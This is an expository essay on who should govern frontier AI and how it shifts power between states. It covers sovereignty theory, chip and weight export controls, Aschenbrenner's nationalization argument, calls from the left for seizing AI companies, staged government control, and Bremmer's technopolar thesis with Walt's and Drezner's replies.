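# States and Advanced AI: Who Should Govern It, and How It Shifts Power Between Nations

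## What it means to govern advanced AI, and who could do it

Private companies build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence, while governments increasingly treat it as a source of national power. Frontier AI refers to the most capable models at any given time, and in 2026 those models come from a small number of firms in the United States and China. Public funding drove the discoveries in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, but private money plays a larger role in AI. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion for the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024.

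Governments have nonetheless begun to decide who gets the results. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, a leading American developer, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). International access to the more widely used model returned only on 1 July. The US government could restrict access to the models without owning them. Ownership and control over access are different sorts of power, and people who argue about AI and the state often have different sorts in mind.

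### The state and sovereignty

A nation-state, or state for short, is a government with recognised authority over a territory and the people in it. Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) gives the best-known definition, which is narrower and based on the means peculiar to states rather than their aims. It defines a state as a group of people who successfully claim a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a particular territory. Anyone else may use force only as far as the state permits.

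No AI company comes close to being a state by Weber's test, because its data centres stand on some state's land and that state's police can enter them. But the test concerns force, and a company can do a great deal without force. It can refuse a customer, change how a model answers millions of people, or withdraw a service that a ministry relies on.

Sovereignty is the final right to decide within a domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives its core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory" and distinguishes authority from power. Power is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, while authority is a right to command that rests on a source people accept as legitimate, such as a constitution. A robber has power over a victim but no authority. Sovereignty also applies between states, which recognise each other's authority and are not supposed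 to interfere with it.

Textbooks usually date the system of sovereign states to the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. After them, European rulers largely stopped intervening in one another's religious affairs, and neither the Pope nor the Holy Roman Emperor seriously challenged the authority of states again. Scholars dispute the date. The treaties do not prescribe a system of sovereign states, and Osiander (2001), in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth*, argues that scholars of international relations judge present trends against a past that is "largely imaginary". The dispute matters here because people often describe powerful technology companies, or proposed world bodies, as a break with an order in which only states held authority. If overlapping authorities survived long after 1648, such arrangements are less new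 than they look.

### Power between states

Sovereign states exist under what scholars call anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above them. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, thought that individuals escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign, but he did not propose that states do the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, this is because people can live fairly securely inside a state even while states distrust one another, as long as open conflict does not break out. Anyone who wants an authority above the state to govern AI has to show why that reasoning no longer holds.

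The balance of power is the distribution of capability among states, which determines what each can force on the others or refuse them. (Some writers instead use the phrase for the theory that states band together against any state that grows strong enough to dominate.) In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz explained much of what states do by anarchy and the distribution of capability, and he treated companies and other non-state bodies as relatively unimportant. That simplification fits AI poorly, because a few private laboratories hold much of the capability and most of the knowledge of how it works.

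Under anarchy, each state has to look after itself, and what one does for its own safety can make others less safe. John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* describes how a state builds arms or forms an alliance, its rivals respond in kind, and the spiral leaves neither side better off.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 that follows this logic closely. In it, W. G. Nicholson weighed building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built one, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, the gains would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson concluded that Britain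 should build, since that was still better than letting Russia build alone. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, an omission that Jervis thought had strongly biased the analysis.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when being exploited does little harm and each side expects the other to cooperate. It also eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when a rival can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Frontier AI largely fails to meet that last condition, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them.

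### What frontier AI is made of

A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, given enough hardware. To train a model, a developer needs compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models), energy, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) rates most of these inputs, and the finished model, on four properties that affect how easy they are to govern. The paper's figures are now dated, but the physical differences behind its ratings remain.

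| | Can others detect it? | Can others withhold it? | Can others count it? | Do few suppliers control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is the easiest of these to seize or block. A chip is a physical object whose processing time can't be used by two people at once, and whoever holds it can disconnect everyone else. Large clusters are also hard to hide, since even in 2024 they held tens of thousands of chips and drew dozens of megawatts. But an aerial photograph of a data centre does not show which models run inside it, so an inspector needs the owner's records. A government can seize or tax any data centre on its own soil. Keeping chips from another country is much harder, because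 it takes influence over a supply chain in which one company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips on machines that only ASML produces. The United States has that influence and has used it since October 2022 to restrict sales to China.

Energy, like compute, is physical and local, so a government that grants building permits and grid connections can stop a data centre before it is built, or tax the power it uses. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers as inputs that a state can build up at home and an adversary can try to degrade, and cites Iran's use of drones against data centres. Some inputs take longer to expand than others, so a country with plenty of chips may still be held back by a shortage of electricity or water. The paper's model is a causal diagram without estimates, so it does not rank the inputs by importance.

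Data and algorithms are easy to keep private but very hard to take back once published, because copying them costs almost nothing and contracts and intellectual property law work poorly across borders.

Talent is the input to AI that a government mostly has to attract. It can fund universities and research and grant or refuse visas, but civil liberties in a free society prevent it from doing much more, and it can't confiscate what a researcher knows. The inflow of talent can also shrink. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. Staff also have some power over what their employers do. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after its employees protested.

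Model weights fall between the physical inputs and the intangible ones. While a company keeps them on its own servers, the government with authority over that company can order it to cut off users, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. The United States placed export controls on chips in 2022. A January 2025 rule extended them to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration withdrew it before its main obligations took effect. The June 2026 order was the first the government enforced against access to a running model. These controls do not work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that weights can spread around the world within hours, and no government can recall the copies. Governments can still control the hardware that runs them, but a single copy of a frontier model may need only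 a few dozen chips, far fewer than training does.

The term "AI sovereignty" is confusing because it describes a degree of capability, whereas sovereignty in the older sense is a right. Clancy and Naugle define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and they propose measuring it as the share of the computing capacity a nation uses that comes from its own sources. A government may have the final legal say over every data centre within its borders and still depend on a foreign model that another government can switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer, and at what cost. They judge that many states could run models on their own hardware. Training new models at the leaders' pace is beyond nearly all of them, since the cost of training multiplies by two to three and a half each year and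 two countries hold about 90% of the relevant computing power.

### Four powers over one model

"Governing AI" can mean at least four things: owning the model, including its weights and the right to profit from them; deciding who may use it and for what; allowing or stopping its training and release; and deciding who must pay compensation or face punishment when it does harm. The theory of sovereignty allows these powers to be divided among different holders. Members of the European Union, for example, decide for themselves on defence, while many of them share decisions on currency and trade.

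The power to govern an AI model can be split among its owner, an export authority, a regulator and a court, as a hypothetical case shows. A company in country A trains and owns a model called Heron. A's trade ministry, which must approve any release abroad, approves its release in country B. B's health regulator allows hospitals to use Heron only for checking prescriptions. Heron fails to flag a fatal dose, and a court in B orders the company to compensate the patient's family. If A's ministry later withdraws its approval, B's hospitals immediately lose Heron, even though its owner has not changed. If A's government buys the company, B's court must deal with a foreign government, and A's ministry must regulate a company that its own government owns.

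Real disputes divide along the same lines. In early 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful military purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Neither side questioned who owned Claude. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Tsiporah Fried interprets the dispute as more about who may define and enforce the limits on use than about what those limits are. The Commerce Department's order in June concerned access and release.

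The power to stop a model's training should be considered separately from the power to control its use. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on use alone would fail against the gravest dangers, because copies of a model are hard to find and a model can do damage while only its developer is using it. Restricting compute is the best way to control training. Control over use lasts only while the model's weights stay private. Once a company publishes them, neither it nor its government can choose who uses the model.

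*The End of the Foundation Model Era* claims that governments have taken authority, for national security purposes, over every dual-use technology (one with civilian and military uses) that changed the power of states, without needing to own the underlying science. Encryption supports only part of that claim. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic publications and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls. It kept its authority over how its own forces used encryption but lost the power to decide who else could have it.

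### Three questions, four positions

Governing advanced AI raises three questions. The first is who will control it, which is a prediction, with laws, contracts and government orders as evidence. The second is how that control changes relations between states. Satellite navigation is a precedent. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. The third question is who ought to control AI, which is a matter of judgement that no forecast can settle. Someone can expect governments to take over and still think it a calamity. Pope Leo XIV, in an encyclical of May 2026 that Fried discusses, rejected the assumption that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern". He was writing about private developers,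 but the point applies equally to a government able to seize a data centre.

Four positions dominate the debate, and they do not all address the same question. The first is that governments should take charge of frontier AI, and will, because they cannot leave so much military and economic power in private hands. The second mainly describes the present, in which technology companies share powers that once belonged to states. The political scientist Ian Bremmer calls this order technopolar. The third is that final authority must sit above the state, because the dangers cross borders and rival governments cannot be relied on to restrain themselves. The fourth is that power over AI should stay divided, because any single holder, whether a government, a company or a world body, could abuse it without anyone strong enough to stop them.

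## The view that governments will and should take charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for government control of frontier AI in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he self-published in June 2024. He mainly predicts that officials, once they see what AI can do in a war, will refuse to leave it with start-ups. He also thinks they would be right, although he says he believes in the private sector and would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in technology. He now has a financial stake in some of his forecasts, since he runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund based on the essay's principles (Fortune, 2026).

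People with very different politics want governments to take charge of AI. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, writing from the American left in October 2026, wants the government to seize the AI companies to break the power of their owners. Aschenbrenner wants it to step in so that the United States stays ahead of China.

### From military advantage to a government project

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers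 and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks.

He attributes that to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much. It might even let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire, by finding submarines with better sensors and sabotaging launchers with swarms of tiny drones. A lead large enough to overpower all rivals is usually called a decisive strategic advantage.

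The Gulf War supports only part of this argument. Coalition troops already had their guided weapons and night sights, after years of manufacture and training, whereas a laboratory that is a year ahead has designs that someone still has to build. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would shorten that step too, though he admits that many frictions could cause delays. His claim that a lead of months might be enough relies more on hacking, which needs no factories.

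Aschenbrenner argues that China could erase the United States' lead by building power plants and data centres faster and stealing the algorithms. In *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, he calls for protecting both model weights and the research secrets behind them, which he considers worth a tenfold to hundredfold increase in computing power. In 2024 Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offers some chance against the most capable states. An unnamed security expert told Aschenbrenner that even a private crash programme would probably not stop China from taking the weights if theft were its top priority. Reducing the chance of theft below 10% would take more or less a government project. The data centres would have no outside connection and would need guards like those of a military base. Researchers would work in secure rooms under constant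 monitoring, with less freedom to leave, and the government could jail people who leak.

The main objection to tight security is that it slows research. Aschenbrenner replies that a single company can't accept a 10% slowdown that its competitors avoid, but the country would gain if every company accepted it, since research at 90% speed is better than research that a rival steals in full. Whether he is right depends on how much security slows research and how much a rival would steal without it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* agrees that companies are far from state-proof security, but predicts that reaching it would slow research a lot, including research on safety. A rival that steals some secrets also still has to put them to use, so a country without tight security would probably keep some of its lead.

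Vetting and confinement could also drive away talent, since researchers who dislike them can resign before the project starts. Aschenbrenner responds by appealing to duty. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* adds that some of today's leading firms were unknown a few years ago. A government that merged the current leaders would be betting that the next important idea will come from one of them.

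The security argument makes a good case for deep government involvement but a weaker one for government ownership, because security may not require a takeover. Aschenbrenner himself notes that private trading firms keep secrets that a competitor could learn in an hour's conversation, and that hackers once stole 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including lab decision-makers and national security leaders, are planning defences against states while the labs stay private.

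Aschenbrenner describes the last step, the government takeover, in *IV. The Project*. He compares it to the American response to Covid. In early March 2020 many American officials still dismissed the danger, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects similar fear in Washington around 2026 or 2027, followed by a government project in 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

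Aschenbrenner leaves the project's legal form open. The labs might become contractors like Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or join the cloud companies and the government in a joint venture. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach nonetheless interprets the plan as the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history. Because the form is left open, the prediction is easier to fulfil than it sounds. It has nearly come true already if ordinary defence contracting counts as the project, but not if the project requires a merged lab at a secure site, since nothing like that exists.

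### Which forecasts have held

Aschenbrenner's economic forecasts have done well so far. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* he put worldwide AI investment in 2026 at about $500 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending that year, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), although some of that is not for AI. He also expected electricity to limit data centres more than chips would. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes utilities that promise a developer 500 megawatts for 2027 and later change the date to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers are not available sooner.

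His forecast that frightening demonstrations would come before a government takeover has also held. He gave hacking as an example, and earlier in 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws, as the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. His prediction that key research secrets would leak to China by the middle of 2026 is harder to judge. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, but outsiders can't easily check this claim.

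The political forecasts have been only partly right. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the United States in the lead (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). His choice of the director of national intelligence to lead it (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026) suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a security matter. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race the country intends to win.

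But the administration has shown little interest in owning the AI companies. Days before the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it might be better if building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive work) were a government project, as Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* relayed in March. But Futurism quotes him as saying he does not think nationalization is "super likely on the current trajectory". The labs have not merged, though Aschenbrenner's date for the government project is still a year or two away.

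### The Manhattan Project as a model

Aschenbrenner's main precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He draws on its slow start as much as its success. After Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the government formed a committee that gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 after months of waiting. The committee then ignored a British finding of March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy with AI as well, before it mobilises on a huge scale. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

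Private money makes an AI project very different from the Manhattan Project. By Aschenbrenner's figures in Situational Awareness, the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at 0.4% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year today, while AI investment of $1 trillion a year would be about 3%. A government AI project would have to buy, direct or seize companies that already have shareholders, lenders and customers, whereas the government in 1942 did not have to take the bomb from anyone. Aschenbrenner points out that a private company, Boeing, built the B-29 bomber, which cost more than the Manhattan Project. But he concedes that private firms are not allowed to possess a finished nuclear weapon, and that his plan would give companies an unprecedented role in a weapon of mass destruction.

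AI also has far more civilian uses than the bomb. The Cairo Review reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the nuclear comparison for this reason. His chips are used for video games, logistics and medical imaging, and he recommends them to his family, which he would not do with an atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to flourish after the emergency, as Boeing's bombers led to the 707 airliner. But in that example the military use came first, whereas people already use frontier AI at work and at home. A government that restricted the best models to a secure facility would take those tools away from them, or at least leave them with older versions.

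*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* instead compares AI to electricity. Every tank and missile relies on electricity, but private firms mostly developed it and still supply it, and the government is one customer among many. Explosives, steel and computing followed a similar pattern. The comparison is a good argument against the view that military importance alone leads to nationalization. It does not answer Aschenbrenner's claim that AI will give its leader a sudden and overwhelming advantage, which electricity never did. Much of the disagreement over the analogy is about whether a short lead in AI would be decisive.

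The Manhattan Project also had a single product, and a test in New Mexico in July 1945 showed that it worked. According to the Cairo Review, there will be no such moment for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, because nobody has clearly defined when it begins. Without an agreed endpoint, officials could not easily tell whether an AI project had succeeded or when to end it. That weakens Aschenbrenner's assurance that companies would return to civilian markets after the initial danger had passed.

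Companies can benefit from the analogy too. Aschenbrenner uses it to justify government control, but it can equally justify public funding without that control. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, observes that arms-race reasoning makes any restraint on AI firms look unpatriotic, like blocking the Apollo programme.

### Control by stages

The Cairo Review essay, written in mid-2026, predicts gradual control instead of a sudden takeover. It sets out four stages for the United States:

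- **Visibility.** Companies report their large training runs, computing clusters and safety incidents, and officials test new models.
- **Conditional permission.** The government gains a say over who may use dangerous capabilities, whether a company may release its weights, and how some training runs proceed.
- **Operational integration.** The labs develop models in classified settings and come to depend on defence contracts. Officials direct part of their capacity and give them priority for chips and power.
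- **Seizure.** The government takes ownership or direct command, either because the earlier stages have failed or because a crisis leaves no time for them.

The middle stages amount to soft nationalization, in which the government controls access, release or use while the company stays private. According to the essay, this is already under way. An executive order of 2026 gave federal officials a voluntary 30-day channel for testing models before release, and several executives reportedly believe that the government now expects this access even though the order makes it voluntary. The AI industry will probably end up something like the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis.

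Governments need not move from one stage to the next, however, and the United States has already retreated from its export rule on model weights and from most of its encryption controls. In the essay's account, particular shocks would push governments further. It lists four for Washington and five for Beijing, which correspond roughly as follows.

| Kind of trigger | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
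| Capability | A model crosses a recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning | The United States or its allies cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's |
| Loss of oversight | Regulators learn of a major training run or release too late, or can't evaluate it | Leading labs rely on offshore clusters, foreign cloud services or foreign capital |
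| Dependence | The armed forces come to rely on frontier models | One lab becomes indispensable and resists state guidance |
| Outside shock | China makes a breakthrough, or a rival pairs frontier models with its military | War or acute crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten access to compute |
| Incident at home | Not among the four, but the essay's conclusion adds a catastrophic cyber or biological incident | Serious misuse, social instability or politically sensitive information that regulators can't contain |

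Neither list includes mass unemployment, which Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, thinks could matter a great deal. Slashdot quotes him warning that an industry that takes people's white-collar jobs and also refuses to help the military will be nationalized.

For China, the essay discusses "state steering" instead of nationalization. The Chinese government already has model registration, cybersecurity reviews, control over computing resources, and party channels into private firms. It can also use procurement and partnerships with state-owned enterprises to make a lab cooperate. It therefore has little need to own the lab, and even after one of the triggers it would probably start with tighter licensing and direct instructions.

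China also has a strong reason to hold back from taking over its labs. A lab whose best engineers left because of bureaucracy could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing, so Chinese policy documents stress pay, mobility and support for private firms. The essay concludes that China is further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to controlling its labs in practice. Beijing risks steering its labs so heavily that it stifles them, while Washington risks leaving its labs alone until a crisis and then intervening in a rush with improvised legal authority.

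### Why it should be the state

Governments might take over AI and make things worse, so the case for welcoming it needs its own argument. The most basic one concerns public authority. If a model could cripple an army, a company that controlled it would hold a means of force outside the monopoly by which Weber defined the state. Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, compares this to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. Constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, he argues, while the AI labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. (He names no case, but OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.)

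These restraints would not automatically cover a secret project. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials this time. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and proposes seven safety features to reduce the risks. Governments can also have authority over an industry without running it, as when they license airlines.

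Aschenbrenner thinks this kind of regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. He imagines officials who must decide whether to delay training for three months because safety tests look ambiguous, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights. He is not confident that a government project would handle this well, but he thinks start-ups would do worse.

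States can also make treaties, which companies can't. Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to pool their work, as Britain and the United States did for nuclear weapons in the Quebec Agreement. The coalition would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence to attack them, if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

A rival that believed the first half of his argument would find this hard to accept, because its safety would depend on a promise from the one side with decisive power. The Cairo Review describes mistrust that already exists between the United States and China. Chinese analysts take the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let private values override national security, and American analysts often regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. Given the security dilemma, a government takeover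 meant to make the United States safer could push China to carry out its own.

In early 2026 the Pentagon made a narrower claim, that a supplier may not forbid a military use that the law allows. The democratic argument for this is that commanders answer to elected officials, while a company answers mainly to its owners. If every supplier wrote its own bans, the armed forces would operate under rules that no voter had approved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to enforce the claim against Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. The law, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president put national security orders ahead of a company's other business.

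The weak point in the Pentagon's position is the word "lawful". Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that few laws yet constrain AI systems, so a promise to stay within the law would still leave the Pentagon free to build much of what Anthropic fears. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim protested, in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, that Congress passed the Defense Production Act for emergencies and national defence, not to extort companies. A supplier's refusal also doesn't stop the government while it can buy elsewhere, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon's claim would be much stronger if one company's model became irreplaceable.

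The left's case begins with the companies' own warnings. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic. On his reading, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman wonders whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and doesn't trust their owners in either case. The republished version of the essay, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), calls the matter a "sovereignty question" and insists that the owners should get no compensation, whereas France paid owners heavily for its nationalizations in the 1980s.

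American law makes it hard for the government to expropriate AI companies. A year earlier, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in Ackerman's newsletter Forever Wars, had set out a route and acknowledged its limits. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry to keep it producing during a labour dispute, and the next year Congress let the president's power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act lapse. Ackerman would wait for an AI crash, when companies in need of rescue would have to accept the government's terms, and would have Congress restore the lapsed power. Even then, the Fifth Amendment would require just compensation for any private property the government took. His plan depends on a different Congress and probably a different Supreme Court, and he raises the possibility of adding justices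 to get one.

Other proposals on the left are more limited. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require the largest AI firms to give half their stock to a public fund and would give the public votes and board seats, according to Fortune (2026). *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) calls for a government takeover of the two companies if investors abandon them. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that the case for going beyond the senator's bill is stronger than most people realise.

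Jacobin also published the opposite view. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI exists to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that nationalizing it would change neither. On the right, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks fears a "corporate-government fusion" that would control what people know and do (Fortune, 2026).

Ackerman and Aschenbrenner would want the government to do nearly opposite things with the companies. Ackerman hopes that public control could turn the industry away from surveillance and military work, whereas Aschenbrenner sees military work as the reason to take control. Because an intelligence chief leads the administration's AI task force, a takeover in the next few years would probably follow Aschenbrenner's priorities, even if supporters on the left had argued for it on other grounds.

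## Ian Bremmer's view: companies share power once held by states

Aschenbrenner and Ackerman both assume a government could take over the AI companies. Ian Bremmer is less sure, because he thinks technology companies already hold part of the power a takeover would require. Bremmer founded Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and GZERO Media, which publishes his commentary. He set out his view in three *Foreign Affairs* essays, published in 2021, 2023 and 2025. All three make forecasts, and the second also proposes a system of international rules for AI.

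### Companies as sovereigns of digital space

Bremmer's main example in "The Technopolar Moment" (2021) is how companies responded to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January that year. Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump, payment companies dropped him, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. In his summary of the essay, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer stresses that the companies acted on their own initiative while Congress and the courts were powerless to respond. He also cites the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian hackers broke into US government agencies. By his account, Microsoft rather than the National Security Agency found the intruders and cut them off.

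Bremmer concluded that the largest technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, a phrase that The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* quoted and disputed. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, Bremmer (2021) wrote that he had never thought of oil companies or banks this way, because they operate in physical territory where a government is in charge. A technology company, he argued, builds its own space, writes the rules and the algorithms, and owns the data. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) adds that the companies also gain power by supplying a growing share of the infrastructure that modern economies need, such as cloud services, payment systems and telecommunications.

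"Sovereignty" is too strong a word if it means the final right to decide. A user whom Facebook suspends can go to court, and a legislature can change the law that Facebook has to follow. The events of January 2021 support a narrower claim, that companies acted within days in a field where public authorities had the right to act but mostly did not. Bremmer's contrast with earlier companies is also weaker than it looks. He lists the East India Company among the firms that worked through governments, but it had its own army and ruled much of India, which brought it closer to Weber's definition of a state than any technology firm has come.

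Bremmer sorts technology companies by their attitude to states, as others sort governments into democracies and autocracies. Globalist companies want governments to leave them alone so they can sell everywhere, and he put Apple and China's Tencent near this group. National champions treat their home government as a partner, as Lockheed did in the twentieth century. He gave Microsoft and Huawei as examples. Techno-utopians expect governments to become irrelevant in their field. He named Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and saw some of the same ambition in Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Jack Ma of Alibaba was a Chinese techno-utopian until the government turned against him.

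Each of the three types of company points to a different future. Bremmer names these futures most clearly in *Who runs the world?*, the text of a 2023 TED talk.

| Future | What would bring it about | What Bremmer expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Technology cold war | The American and Chinese governments assert themselves in digital space, and companies line up behind them | The digital world splits in two, other countries have to choose a side, and Europe has little room of its own |
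| Globalized digital order | Companies refuse to align with governments and keep pursuing growth everywhere | Companies stay sovereign in digital space, and Europe gains influence because it writes the most thoughtful rules |
| Technopolar order | Digital space becomes the main arena of power while governments keep losing ground | Companies become the central players in world politics, and central banks could matter less if cryptocurrencies replaced national ones |

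Bremmer called all three futures "wholly plausible" and did not say which was most likely. His prediction is hard to prove wrong, since most outcomes would resemble one of the three. In the first, companies could still mainly serve their governments, which is close to what his critics expected.

### Walt and Drezner defend the state

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied in *Foreign Policy* within weeks. In the extract reprinted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he advises anyone betting on the future to back states over technology companies. He argues that the number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945 because national groups still want the security and autonomy that only self-government provides. In an emergency, people turn to their government, not to the head of Apple. Governments also grant companies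 their legal privileges, such as limited liability and the American law that shields platforms from lawsuits over users' posts. Huawei suddenly lost access to the chips it needed because a government blocked the sales. States also control the legitimate use of force, and citizens in nearly every country will risk their lives for their state.

Bremmer had already granted much of this. In his summary of the 2021 essay, he calls corporations creations of the state and notes that their servers, money and staff are all in territory that some state controls. He doubts whether governments are able and willing to use the power this gives them. His two examples also partly answer Walt's point about emergencies, since companies responded before the government did in both. But neither example shows a government trying and failing to overrule a company. Bremmer needs a case like that to show that companies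 rival states rather than just fill in for them.

A year later Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, looked for such cases and found the opposite. In *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, he points out that Washington went ahead with new restrictions on chip sales to China even though they hurt globalist firms such as Apple and Intel. A TikTok insider had told the *Washington Post* that the Chinese government would rather see the company die than let an American buyer have its algorithms. Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, and a European commissioner immediately reminded him that the platform would have to follow European rules. Drezner thinks capital often depends on the state, the reverse of what Marxists like to say. He adds that Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made a claim similar to Bremmer's about multinational companies half a century ago, and that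 decades of scholarship then showed that world politics had not been transformed.

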